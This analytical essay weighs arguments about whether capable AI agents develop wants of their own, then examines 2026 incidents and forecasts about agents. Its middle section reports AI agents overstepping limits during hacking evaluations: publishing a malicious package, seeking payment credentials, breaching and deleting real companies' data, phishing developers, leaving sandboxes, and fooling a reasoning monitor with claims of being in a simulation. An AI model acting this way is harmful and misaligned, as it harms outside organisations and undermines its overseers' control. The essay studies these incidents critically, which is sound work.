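7. What a system wants need not be what its developers trained it to pursue or what its user asked for.
8. To a system that is good at overcoming obstacles, an attempt to shut it down is one more obstacle.

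The first five steps are hard to dispute, largely because step 4 defines wanting as the persistence that step 3 requires. Soares calls the point "almost tautological". Steps 7 and 8 make the argument alarming, and Soares admits offering even less support for step 7 than for the earlier steps.

That support is mostly an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans came to want good food, warmth and the admiration of friends. These wants led to descendants anyway, so until people invented birth control, an observer might have thought that descendants were the goal. One commenter doubted that a careful observer would have made this mistake, because people probably tried to prevent pregnancy as soon as they understood its cause. An Egyptian medical text from around 1850 BCE contains contraceptive recipes. If the commenter is right, anyone who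 watched people in enough different situations could have seen that descendants weren't the goal, which is mildly encouraging for those who test AI systems.

Other commenters questioned step 3. Soares accepts that, in a limited sense, a chess program wants to win, since it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. But one reader objected that the program does nothing if someone knocks over the board or refuses to move its pieces. It plans far ahead and overcomes every obstacle that chess allows, without wanting anything outside the game. The wants a task requires may therefore extend only to the obstacles it contains. This makes the choice of training tasks important, because a coding agent that has to get around broken tools and missing permissions during training learns to deal with obstacles much more like security restrictions than any in chess.

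Another objection was that a system could help with long tasks by only answering questions. It might supply the design of a fusion power plant, with instructions for obtaining the materials and managing the project, while people did the rest. Readers replied by quoting an earlier comment in which Soares had argued that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance, so a planner has to observe what happens along the way. A full plan for a series of biological experiments, for example, would have to cover every combination of results. Just 20 experiments with two possible results each would require $2^{20}$, or about a million, branches.

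But someone could ask the model for the best next action after each result, as an agent loop does. Whether "it" wants anything then depends on whether "it" means the model or the whole system. A commenter suggested that a model might want nothing, while the model and a scaffold that repeatedly prompts it for ways to advance a goal together behave like something that wants that goal.

### Christiano's objection

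The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought that the argument moved between two senses of "want". In the first sense, a system wants X if, when prompted to get X, it finds good strategies and adapts them to obstacles. Christiano replied that "you can control what it wants by giving it a different prompt". If asked to maximise Y, the same system will pursue Y just as well. In the second sense, a system wants X regardless of the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on this second sense, because they assume that people can't control what the AI wants or test for it.

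A coding agent has spent an hour trying to make some tests pass when the user asks it to abandon the repair and delete the tests. An agent that wants passing tests only in the first sense will delete them, while one that wants them in the second sense might save a copy somewhere else first. Both could have been equally persistent during that hour, so we can't tell them apart by persistence alone. The first five numbered steps establish wanting in the first sense, but step 8 requires wanting in the second. Step 7 is the only step that connects the two senses, and it has the least support.

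Christiano's objection was that skill at long tasks doesn't by definition imply wants in the second sense, so the claim that agents will have them needs a separate argument. The objection doesn't imply that agents will be safe. Another participant noted that Christiano expected AI systems to end up wanting reward, which would be such a want.

Some of Soares's defenders replied that wanting comes in degrees. One wrote that language models already want things when developers have trained them suitably and placed them in a scaffold, and that later systems would want things to a greater degree. Another thought that any system that could answer hard and varied enough questions would probably have goals, and that answering questions was unlikely to be the main one. This is possible, but it mostly restates step 7 and adds little support for it.

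Human wants also vary in how firmly people hold them. A commenter compared many of them to an apple pie business that forms when pies are profitable and dissolves when they aren't, without trying to keep itself going. Someone else answered that the owner's wish for money or status lasts much longer than the business. If agents are similar, they might drop an assigned task as easily as the owner drops the pie business, and it would matter more whether they have a longer-lasting want behind it.

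In a December 2024 review, Steven Byrnes defended the post's central observation but concluded that the post didn't prove disaster likely. Byrnes writes that language models don't work hard at long-term goals by themselves, which relieves people worried about AI but is a problem to fix for people who want an AI that can found and run companies. Fixing that problem would remove the reason for relief.

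Byrnes also lists three ways this could still turn out well. An AI could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and integrity could take priority when the two conflict. Its wants could be structured so that turning against people never seems attractive. Or developers could resist the commercial pressure to build systems that pursue long-term goals by themselves, and keep people involved in each decision.

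### A prediction about novels

One commenter asked Soares for predictions that could prove the theory wrong, since companies were going to train AI for long tasks anyway and the results would arrive fairly soon. The commenter also offered a prediction, giving a 70% probability that by 1 December 2025 AI would be able to write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a novel picked at random from a typical American bookshop. If that happened, the commenter saw an 85% chance that an AI "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Together these figures imply a probability of about 60% ($0.70\times0.85\approx0.60$) that AI would become good at this long task without becoming less tool-like.

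Anyone can judge the part about novels by running the comparison. But one reply pointed out that people mostly disagreed about the other part, and that the prediction included no way to measure whether an AI was tool-like. Another reply argued that measuring this would require many more scientific insights. It said that the difference between a tool and an agent is as poorly understood as the difference between living and non-living matter, and that a premature definition would only add confusion.

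The person who made the prediction answered that a bet doesn't need a formal definition, only people to judge it. A random sample of AI researchers could, for example, rate how much a system seemed to want things. This seems right, and it exposes a weakness in Soares's position. He was confident that the models of 2023 showed little wanting, so he must have based that judgment on something, and others could look for the same thing in later models.

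Another commenter proposed, as a partial definition, that a tool-like system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world. A calculator, for example, maps inputs to outputs, and nothing beyond the calculation affects what it does. Building it into a system that pursues an outcome in the world doesn't change the calculator. This definition is close to Christiano's distinction, and it suggests testing an agent by changing its instructions or the facts it is given and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

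### Agents that attacked real systems

The leading agents of late 2026 can finish some tasks that take a person about a working week, so we can now check whether wants came with the skill. In the behaviourist sense, they did. GPT-5.1 returned to its assigned investment goal after another model had drifted from it, and the agents that built browser games kept working toward their goal even when they departed from their original plans. Soares's first five steps predict this, but so does Christiano's account, because the agents were pursuing what their prompts told them to pursue. To tell the two accounts apart, we need cases in which completing the task conflicts with what the people in charge want, and several of these occurred by accident in 2026.

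On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, according to its September alignment assessment (Anthropic, 2026).

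All four incidents happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts listed the systems the models were allowed to attack. The usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, as is standard in such tests. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

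In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 decided to put a malicious package on PyPI, an online library that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use credentials for payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When this failed, it found a free disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked, registered, and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security company's database.

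The run closely matches Soares's description of a system that finds a way past every obstacle. The agent also looked for money, though nobody had told it to, because money would help with the task. An agent can therefore try to acquire resources without wanting them for their own sake or having any secret goal.

In another incident, the internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica and attacked, but stopped when it later realised its mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

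The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute gives models open internet access and disables some safety filters to test what they can do. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to the technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. An Anthropic agent created fake online personas, sent phishing emails to real developers and tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project. These efforts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

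### Whether the agents wanted anything beyond the task

In July, Anthropic first explained these as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, so they appeared to have attacked real targets by mistake. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

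Anthropic based this change partly on experiments in which it restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model individual tool results from the run without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so the original's mistake wasn't due to a lack of knowledge.

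Other models responded better to new information. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 continued much less often. The internal research model had originally stopped by itself, but it continued the attack from most of the points where Anthropic restarted it, so it may have stopped partly by luck.

Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. The models didn't coordinate with other agents or try to hide what they had done, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. This is fairly good evidence against independent goals, because the models' unexpected access gave them an opportunity to copy themselves elsewhere or collect money for later, and over runs of many hours they used it only to look for the flag.

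Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since "reckless" is a less frightening description of its product than "has its own aims". But in the same assessment, the company withdrew a more favourable account it had given in July. The company also published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI did not yet know when its agent had understood that its actions were real. The institute asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", according to The Record. Anthropic's September assessment doesn't cover this incident. The agent tried to deceive outsiders with fake personas and phishing emails, which is a serious fault but differs from deceiving its developers to pursue something else.

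*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) warns against reading too much into such behaviour. It compares research on whether AI systems scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. The story of the PyPI account is also an anecdote, and its vividness makes it easy to imagine that the model was determined to break in. Anthropic got better evidence when it restarted the run, changed what the model saw, and compared the results. The same warning applies to reassuring interpretations, as Anthropic found when it took the model's talk of a simulation at face value.

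Mythos 5 behaved as though finishing the task mattered a great deal and avoiding harm mattered too, but not enough. People wanted it to solve the exercise without harming outsiders, so it wasn't simply doing what they wanted. Nor was it pursuing the flag no matter what, since it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Its behavior resembles the first of Byrnes's three ways out, with the wrong want usually winning.

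The balance between the two seems to depend on training. In Anthropic's simulated recreation of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models attacked only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate in real systems could be lower. Anthropic couldn't find a single cause of the biased reasoning, but reduced it by adding training environments aimed at alignment.

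These results give some support to a weaker form of step 7 than Soares suggested. Users want a task done within limits that they often don't state. A model trained mainly on whether it completes tasks may come to pursue completion with less regard for those limits. What the system pursues would then differ from what people want, even though both involve the same flag. The behavior would also fit Christiano's expectation that systems will want reward, because capturing the flag would normally earn it. We can't tell from the incidents whether Mythos 5 was pursuing the flag, reward or the completion of tasks in general, since all three would lead to the same actions.

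Christiano's claim that a different prompt can redirect such a system also needs qualifying. The prompts in the four Anthropic incidents didn't limit which systems the models could attack, and Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorisation suggests that clearer instructions might have prevented some of the damage. But Anthropic's later tests included an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated limits, and Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models tested to act against outsiders or leave its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. It is evidently easier to choose such an agent's task than to control what it will do to complete it.

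Testing for this is also difficult. Anthropic's pre-release evaluations hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it too accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Christiano had said that arguments about AI risk depend on people being able to neither control nor test for what an AI wants. Both problems appeared here to some degree, although the system showed no sign of wanting anything except to finish its exercise.

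The incidents provide less evidence about what an agent would do with no task to finish. Researchers could test this more directly by letting an agent complete its exercise, leaving it connected to a realistic simulated internet, and recording whether it does anything more. They could also replace the task halfway through and check whether the agent tries to continue the old one.

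## When present failures are evidence about future agents

Soares replied to his critics that the language models of 2023 were too weak at long tasks to test his theory. Believers in agents often respond to failures similarly, saying that it is too early to judge and that later systems will do better. Critics answer that anyone can keep saying this forever. Both sides can be right, because a failure may be strong evidence against one claim about agents and almost no evidence against another.

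### Four claims about agents

People who argue about the future of agents usually have one of these claims in mind:

- Agents work now.
- Agents will work by a named date.
- Agents will work eventually.
- The agents that work will be built from language models.

In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, Marcus (2025) distinguished the failures of current agents from the prospects of future ones. He knew of no reliable agents, except maybe in very narrow uses. Earlier that year, he had written that agents able to do anything a user asks would probably not arrive this decade. Yet he expected agents eventually to be among the biggest time-savers humanity has ever known, so anyone who cites his list of failures to show that agents will never work has misread him. He seriously doubted that language models would be the basis for such agents, and he favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine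 neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

Most of the failures on that list bear on the claim that agents work now. Agents failed 70% of the time on some tasks in a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of office work. In a bookkeeping test that used a year of real account data, their errors grew over time. Some people who build agents agreed that they fell short. Sherwin Wu, head of engineering for OpenAI's developer platform, told Fortune (2025) that he didn't think agents had "really lived up to their promise".

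A failure counts against language models only if the model caused it. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon disclosed a loss of $500 million in a single month as agents "ran wild to little effect", and that Ford brought back human engineers to work alongside its AI systems. Sivulka, whose views the article describes, told companies they had "just hired a million bad employees". He compares the episode to American railways in the 1830s, which expanded enormously without any system for coordinating trains until a fatal collision in 1841 forced companies to invent one. The collision was evidence about scheduling, but little evidence about whether locomotives could work. If the comparison holds, companies could prevent many of these losses with the same models and better management.

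Expert opinion about language models is also easy to misapply. According to Slashdot's summary of a 2025 news report, more than three quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought current methods were unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Their answers are evidence about current methods, but don't show that they thought AGI was impossible. A useful agent could also fall well short of AGI.

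Success is less selective than failure. If an LLM agent can do a certain job today, all four claims are true for that job.

### How much a failure should change the estimate

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should move someone's estimate. If $C$ is the claim and $F$ is the failure:

$$P(C\mid F)=\frac{P(C)\,P(F\mid C)}{P(C)\,P(F\mid C)+P(\text{not }C)\,P(F\mid \text{not }C)}$$

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to the claim that agents will work eventually, and then learns that today's agents fail at most of their tasks. Such a high failure rate is very likely if working agents will never come, say 0.95. But it is also likely if they are coming, say 0.8, since most technologies work badly before they work well. The new estimate is:

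$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.95}\approx 0.46$$

The estimate has dropped by only four percentage points. Now suppose instead that the person learns that agents haven't improved at all in two years. This would be surprising if working agents were on their way, say 0.2, and unsurprising otherwise, say 0.7:

$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.7}\approx 0.22$$

Two years of stagnation are much stronger evidence than a high failure rate, because the strength of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under the other. A good argument that a flaw is built in can substitute for a trend that nobody has had time to observe, because if the flaw can't be removed, the failure rate will stay high.

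The same failure rate is much stronger evidence against claims about the near future:

| Claim, each starting at 50% | Chance of today's failure rate if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents work now | 0.02 | 0.95 | 2% |
| Agents will work within six months | 0.4 | 0.95 | 30% |
| Agents will work eventually | 0.8 | 0.95 | 46% |

The rule also means that a critic who would lower the estimate to 22% after two years of stagnation has to raise it after two years of improvement. With the same numbers, improvement has a probability of 0.8 if agents are coming and 0.3 if they aren't, so the estimate should rise to 73%. Likewise, a believer who cites that improvement has to accept that its absence would have been evidence against their view.

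Some failures are very weak evidence about future agents. Millions of people use these systems, so someone will post a ridiculous mistake whether the systems are wrong once in ten answers or once in ten thousand. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (2026), a critic of the industry, warns other critics not to confuse the mistakes they share online with what users experience every day. The failure rate on a fixed set of tasks is better evidence, especially when someone measures it more than once.

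Even then, the trend depends on the measure. METR estimates that the 50% time horizon roughly doubled between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Someone who needed high reliability would have seen little progress between the two models.

### The first-step fallacy

Critics have a good reason to distrust trends. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes the first-step fallacy, a term the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that AI research has been moving along a continuum that ends in real intelligence, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

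AI researchers have often mistaken early successes for progress toward general intelligence. In 1960, two years after the US Navy had presented an early neural network as the embryo of a computer that would walk and talk, Herbert Simon declared that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In Mitchell's account, researchers repeatedly succeeded at narrow tasks and then ran into a problem they hadn't expected, usually common sense. She also explains that a rising test score can be misleading, because a system may learn a statistical shortcut that gives correct answers on the test but is useless elsewhere.

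Bergstrom and West's lesson *The First-Step Fallacy* applies the charge to language models. It parodies believers who admit that the models can't yet do mathematics or write good scientific papers, and that they often make things up, but who reply that they will only get better, so "just wait another six months". The lesson, which includes a search from January 2025, is now partly out of date. By July 2026 a language model had solved open problems in mathematics, so waiting turned out to be good advice about mathematics, but models still make things up.

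Progress can be evidence that a goal will be reached, and the fallacy is to treat it as proof. The evidence is better when the ability that is improving is of the same kind as the goal. We know that climbing a tree won't lead to the moon because the moon is far beyond the top of any tree. An agent that used to repair small software faults and can now repair large ones seems to be improving at the same kind of task. It is less clear that better repairs lead to good judgement about which research is worth doing, and when models designed evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful.

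The remaining distance to AGI also matters. *AI is Racing Forward* argues that AI can be advancing rapidly even if AGI is still a long way off.

Critics make their own version of the mistake when they treat a difficulty as an impossibility. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a reply to Dreyfus, the AI researcher Seymour Papert especially ridiculed the argument that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, according to the paper's abstract. Robots have since played table tennis against people. Dreyfus was right that his contemporaries were overconfident, but that didn't make him a good judge of what machines would never do.

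### How long a trend can be expected to last

A common reply to charts of AI progress is that all exponentials eventually flatten into an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid). *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay, accepts this but points out that it doesn't show when the curve will flatten. A critic who says that progress will level off before a certain point should therefore have a model of what drives it and when that will run out. Without such a model, the essay recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process nobody understands will last about as long again as it has lasted so far.

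In the version that the essay's figures imply, a trend that has lasted $t$ years has this probability of ending within the next $x$ years:

$$P(\text{ends within } x)=\frac{x}{t+x}$$

The essay dates the current trend from 2019, seven years earlier, so the chance that the trend ends within two years is $2/9$, or about 22%.

This is some reason to doubt critics who simply feel that progress must be about to stop. But the result depends on the starting date, which the essay describes as somewhat arbitrary. If we instead date the present trend from the first models trained to reason at length, about two years before the essay, the chance that it ends within another two years is 50%. And even if the trend continues, the formula doesn't show whether it will reach the level in question.

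One of the essay's examples supports critics like Marcus more than believers in language models. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each one until it reached its limits, then replaced it. In the 1930s, someone could have correctly predicted that propeller aircraft would never fly at 3,000 km/h, but would have been wrong to conclude that no aircraft would. Language models may likewise reach their limits before they can support working agents. That would refute the claim that agents will be built from them, but not the claim that agents will eventually work.

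### Flaws said to belong to the architecture

Critics wouldn't need to wait for a trend if they could show that language models have a flaw nobody can remove. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) try to show such a flaw by counting operations. A language model performs roughly $N^2d$ operations to process an input of $N$ tokens, each represented by $d$ numbers, whatever the input asks. On the researchers' computer, one small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations for any input of 17 tokens, whether it was a question about renewable energy or an algebra puzzle.

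Some tasks need more steps than this. Listing every string of $k$ tokens from a set of $n$, for example, takes about $n^k$ steps. Sikka and Sikka conclude that when a prompt contains a task above a certain complexity, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". They add that a second agent can't reliably check the first one's work, because checking is often just as hard. Confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with every alternative, for instance, would mean examining about $10^{17}$ routes.

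The limit is real, but it applies to a single pass through the model, which produces one token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning makes 10,000 passes, and an agent loop adds many more. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, because each pass has the same limit and the number of reasoning tokens is far too small for many complex tasks. Their point about the number of tokens has some force, but the limit on each pass doesn't rule out a long calculation, since any long calculation consists of short steps, including one done with a pencil. An agent can also write a program and run it on an ordinary processor, as models did with Tower of Hanoi.

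Sikka and Sikka's examples don't separate language models from other systems very well either. Writing out two $n\times n$ matrices in a prompt takes at least $2n^2$ tokens, so a single pass already involves more operations than the $n^3$ that the usual method of multiplying them requires. Nobody can check $10^{17}$ routes one by one, but people run delivery companies without doing so. Sikka and Sikka also grant that several models working together can do more than one, and that combining models with more rigorous methods is an active area of work. Their theorem is a reason not to trust a bare model's immediate answer to a hard computation, but it is little evidence about what agents can become.

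False answers are stronger evidence for the critics, because they have persisted despite years of attempts to eliminate them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged a model's mistakes. The more they pushed back, the more the model tried to persuade them, using techniques such as flattery. This is especially worrying for agents, because it weakens the human check that might otherwise catch an error.

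Sources disagree about whether the flaw belongs to the architecture. Salvaggio writes that hallucinations are mathematically impossible to eliminate. A source quoted by Axios instead blames developers' priorities, because they optimise for speed, helpfulness and finished tasks, none of which is the same as truth. Developers could change those priorities without abandoning language models. Even if hallucinations can't be eliminated, an agent can still be useful if its error rate is low enough for the job or something catches its errors.

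Defenders can also point to flaws that looked fundamental and then disappeared:

- In 2022, Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* noted that GPT-3 struggled with basic arithmetic.
- *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) found that more than half of one agent's unfinished tasks ended with the agent repeating itself in a loop. Such limitations, the researchers wrote, "seem unlikely to improve predictably as language models scale". Kwa and colleagues later found that repeating failed actions had become a rare cause of failure.
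- Planning puzzles with disguised names defeated most models in 2024 and hardly troubled a good one a year or so later.
- *The Ghost in the Goalpost* described a benchmark of abstract puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, on which the best model scored below 30%, as a gap that scaling alone had shown no ability to close. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

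*The Ghost in the Goalpost* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on "barriers that end up dissolving within the big blob of compute". The record of such barriers dissolving should make people less confident in claims that the next flaw is built in. But defenders chose these examples after the fact, and some flaws have survived, including false answers and the ease with which outsiders can trick agents into misbehaving. A fairer test would be to list all the supposed limits at one time and later count how many remain.

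Developers changed their training methods and gave models tools and better scaffolds, so the examples also don't show that compute alone removed the barriers. A critic who said in 2023 that a bigger GPT-4 wouldn't be enough may have been right.

### Promises without a date

If agents fail this year or next, that won't disprove the claim that they will eventually work. Critics regard this as a serious defect in the claim. *Are you feeling it?* compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. In the same article, the philosopher Shannon Vallor notes that computers and the internet already existed when people promoted them as the future, whereas AGI doesn't exist.

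No single observation can refute an undated promise. Its probability can still fall, provided that the person who makes it is willing to say roughly when it should come true. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that someone gives a 50% chance to working agents and spreads it evenly over the next 20 years. If five years pass without them, a quarter of that 50% is gone, and the estimate falls to:

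$$\frac{0.375}{0.375+0.5}\approx 0.43$$

After 15 years of failure, the probability falls to 20%, and after 20 years it falls to zero. Someone who spreads the same 50% over 200 years would still be at 47% after 20 years of failure. That belief isn't irrational, but it gives people little reason to invest or pass a law this year. People are being inconsistent when they use the long timescale to defend the claim but ask for money as if they believed the short one.

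Sceptics also make predictions without dates. Marcus predicted in 2025 that people will "someday" see the failure of current agents as a reflection of a massive mistake. Good results from agents this year would not refute that prediction, because it has no deadline. His doubt that language models will ever be the right basis for agents is easier to test, since a reliable agent built on one would refute it.

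### "That was not a real agent"

Both sides can also protect a claim by changing what the words mean. When an agent fails, a believer can say it was never a real agent. ITPro's *Businesses are being taken for fools with AI agents* reports that the research firm Gartner expects companies to scrap 40% of AI agents by 2027. Gartner has also warned companies against tools that are essentially repackaged chatbots or older office automation. Furze (2026), in *The Window of Critique for AI is Closing Fast*, makes a similar complaint about Microsoft's Copilot Agents, which he calls custom chatbots and "not much of an agent".

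The claim that a failed product was not a real agent is often true. Furze says he prefers Willison's definition, and a chatbot without tools doesn't meet it, whether or not customers like the chatbot. The claim becomes an evasion when a company counts a product as an agent in its sales figures and stops doing so when the product fails. A useful test is whether the speaker would still have said the product wasn't an agent if it had succeeded.

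Sceptics can do the same with successes. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that people who think AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. The distinction is fair, because agents do much worse at ordinary work than on benchmarks. But if every test stops counting once a model passes it, no success could ever count. Marcus's forecasts carry the same risk because they make an exception for "narrow use cases". Programming might have seemed a narrow use in early 2025, but it is hard to call it narrow once agents do other kinds of work by programming.

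Salvaggio accepts that agents now write code and keep rewriting it until it works, but maintains that language models are still "stochastic parrots", which reproduce statistically likely patterns from their training data. He calls the new systems a "stochastic flock". The parrot label may be defensible as a description of the mechanism. But if a parrot can do all this, critics can no longer use the label to predict what a system will fail to do.

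In 1976, as Mitchell recounts, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned researchers against giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" and then believing the names. He advised them to call the thing "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. The same substitution works for "agent". Once both sides agree on what G0034 should do, such as keep a calendar for a month with no more than one mistake, the name either side uses doesn't affect the result.

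People can also change their minds. The podcast host Rob Wiblin recalls that Karpathy called agents "slop" in October 2025 and two months later described them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". Wiblin finds the evidence of acceleration less decisive than it first looks, because models still struggle with complex real-world tasks.

### Whether simple tests predict later ability

Measurements that reveal an ability before it is complete would help. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues looked for some in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (NeurIPS 2025). They supposed that an agent needs persistence, dexterity and adaptability before it can work on long tasks by itself. They designed simple tests of these traits, which software can generate in any number, and compared agents' results on these tests with their scores on SWE-bench, the benchmark of software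 repairs.

A test of adaptability based on developmental psychology correlated with SWE-bench at $r=0.95$, where 1 is a perfect linear correlation. Three other tests correlated at above 0.8. One test that takes an agent only about 10 steps correlated strongly with many that take hundreds. The researchers used the simple tests to predict SWE-bench scores, and the predictions were correct but had large error bars.

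One reason to expect such results, given in *PACE* (2026), is that simple and complex tests draw on some of the same underlying abilities. This overlap is also a reason for caution, because better models tend to do better at nearly everything, and a test of adaptability could correlate with SWE-bench even if adaptability isn't what matters. When there are several tests to choose from, the best correlation will also look somewhat stronger than it is. Finally, the study compared agents that already existed. Finding out whether a test predicts later ability would require recording its results and comparing them with how new models perform.

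In May 2024, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, built tests of abilities it thought a model would need to scheme against its developers. That December, it published tests of scheming itself. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (Apollo Research, 2025) compares the results of 22 models on both. Scores on the earlier tests predicted scores on the later ones poorly to moderately. The easy versions of the earlier tests were somewhat useful, but the hard versions were uninformative or misleading, partly because they depended on a single unexpected insight and many models scored zero.

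A score of zero, which critics like to cite, doesn't show how close a model is to succeeding. ARC-AGI-3 had the same problem at its launch in March 2026, when the leading models all scored under 1%. One reached 100% in November.

It also helps to know which ability was missing. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) uses a set of more than 13,000 tests of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. An agent that doesn't find a hidden object may lack this understanding, or it may be bad at moving around, so the set includes basic control tasks that test its other abilities. OpenAI ran a similar control when it preserved its model's reasoning between moves in ARC-AGI-3. The score nearly tripled, which showed that much of the failure was due to lost memory.

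### Criticism that needs no forecast

Much criticism of present systems is about what they do now. An article in Scientific American describes speech-recognition software that adds things nobody said. In one transcript, the software added "um, which were Black" after "two other girls and one lady". In another, it invented a killing. Someone whose words appear in such a transcript has a valid complaint today, and it would remain valid even if the next version were perfect.

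The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that the promise of imminent AGI is "tilting the scales" in many debates about how AI affects society. If people expect a future system to solve everything, the harms of the present one can look like a temporary inconvenience. Critics who reply that AGI will never arrive accept that the debate is about the forecast. They could instead ask who bears those harms now, and whether they agreed to.

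Salvaggio thinks that critics weaken their own case when they add "and it doesn't even work!" Systems that don't work wouldn't threaten anyone's job, and if the industry were bound to collapse, critics would only have to wait. Many of his objections get stronger as agents improve. People can use them to produce software faster than anyone can review it, and a program that works for its maker may fail for someone in different circumstances. He gives the example of a household finance calculator that suits a single man but leads to overdraft fees for a single mother. If a government uses agents to decide on benefits, a retiree may have to deal with a wrongful refusal so that an office can save time.

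Furze is worried because he expects agents to become as hard to criticise as telephone infrastructure once their workings are hidden behind a convenient product. In 1996 an Australian Senate committee devoted a chapter of a report to the environmental impact of that infrastructure, and recommended that phone companies lose their exemption from local planning laws. The companies kept the exemption, and by then the network worked so well that nobody noticed.

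## How forecasts about agents have turned out

In 2025 several prominent people made forecasts about agents with specific dates, and enough time has passed to check most of them. Company leaders often overestimated how soon businesses would hand work to agents, while most outside forecasters underestimated how fast the systems would improve.

### The year agents would join the workforce

In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year, with a real effect on what companies produced. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January, Kevin Weil, the company's chief product officer, predicted that ChatGPT would go that year from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you" (Axios, *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says*, 2025).

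Both forecasts were easy to meet if read literally. Altman said only what "may" happen, and two days after Weil spoke, OpenAI released a preview of Operator, an agent that does tasks on the web. Axios (2025) was unimpressed because the demonstrations only offered slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order groceries.

But people heard a much bigger promise, which other executives encouraged. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, said at Davos that today's chief executives would probably be the last to "manage a workforce of only human beings". Axios' *Fierce debate at Davos over AI's business value* (2025) reported his remark, and also reported that many companies had already run AI pilot programmes without finding value across the business.

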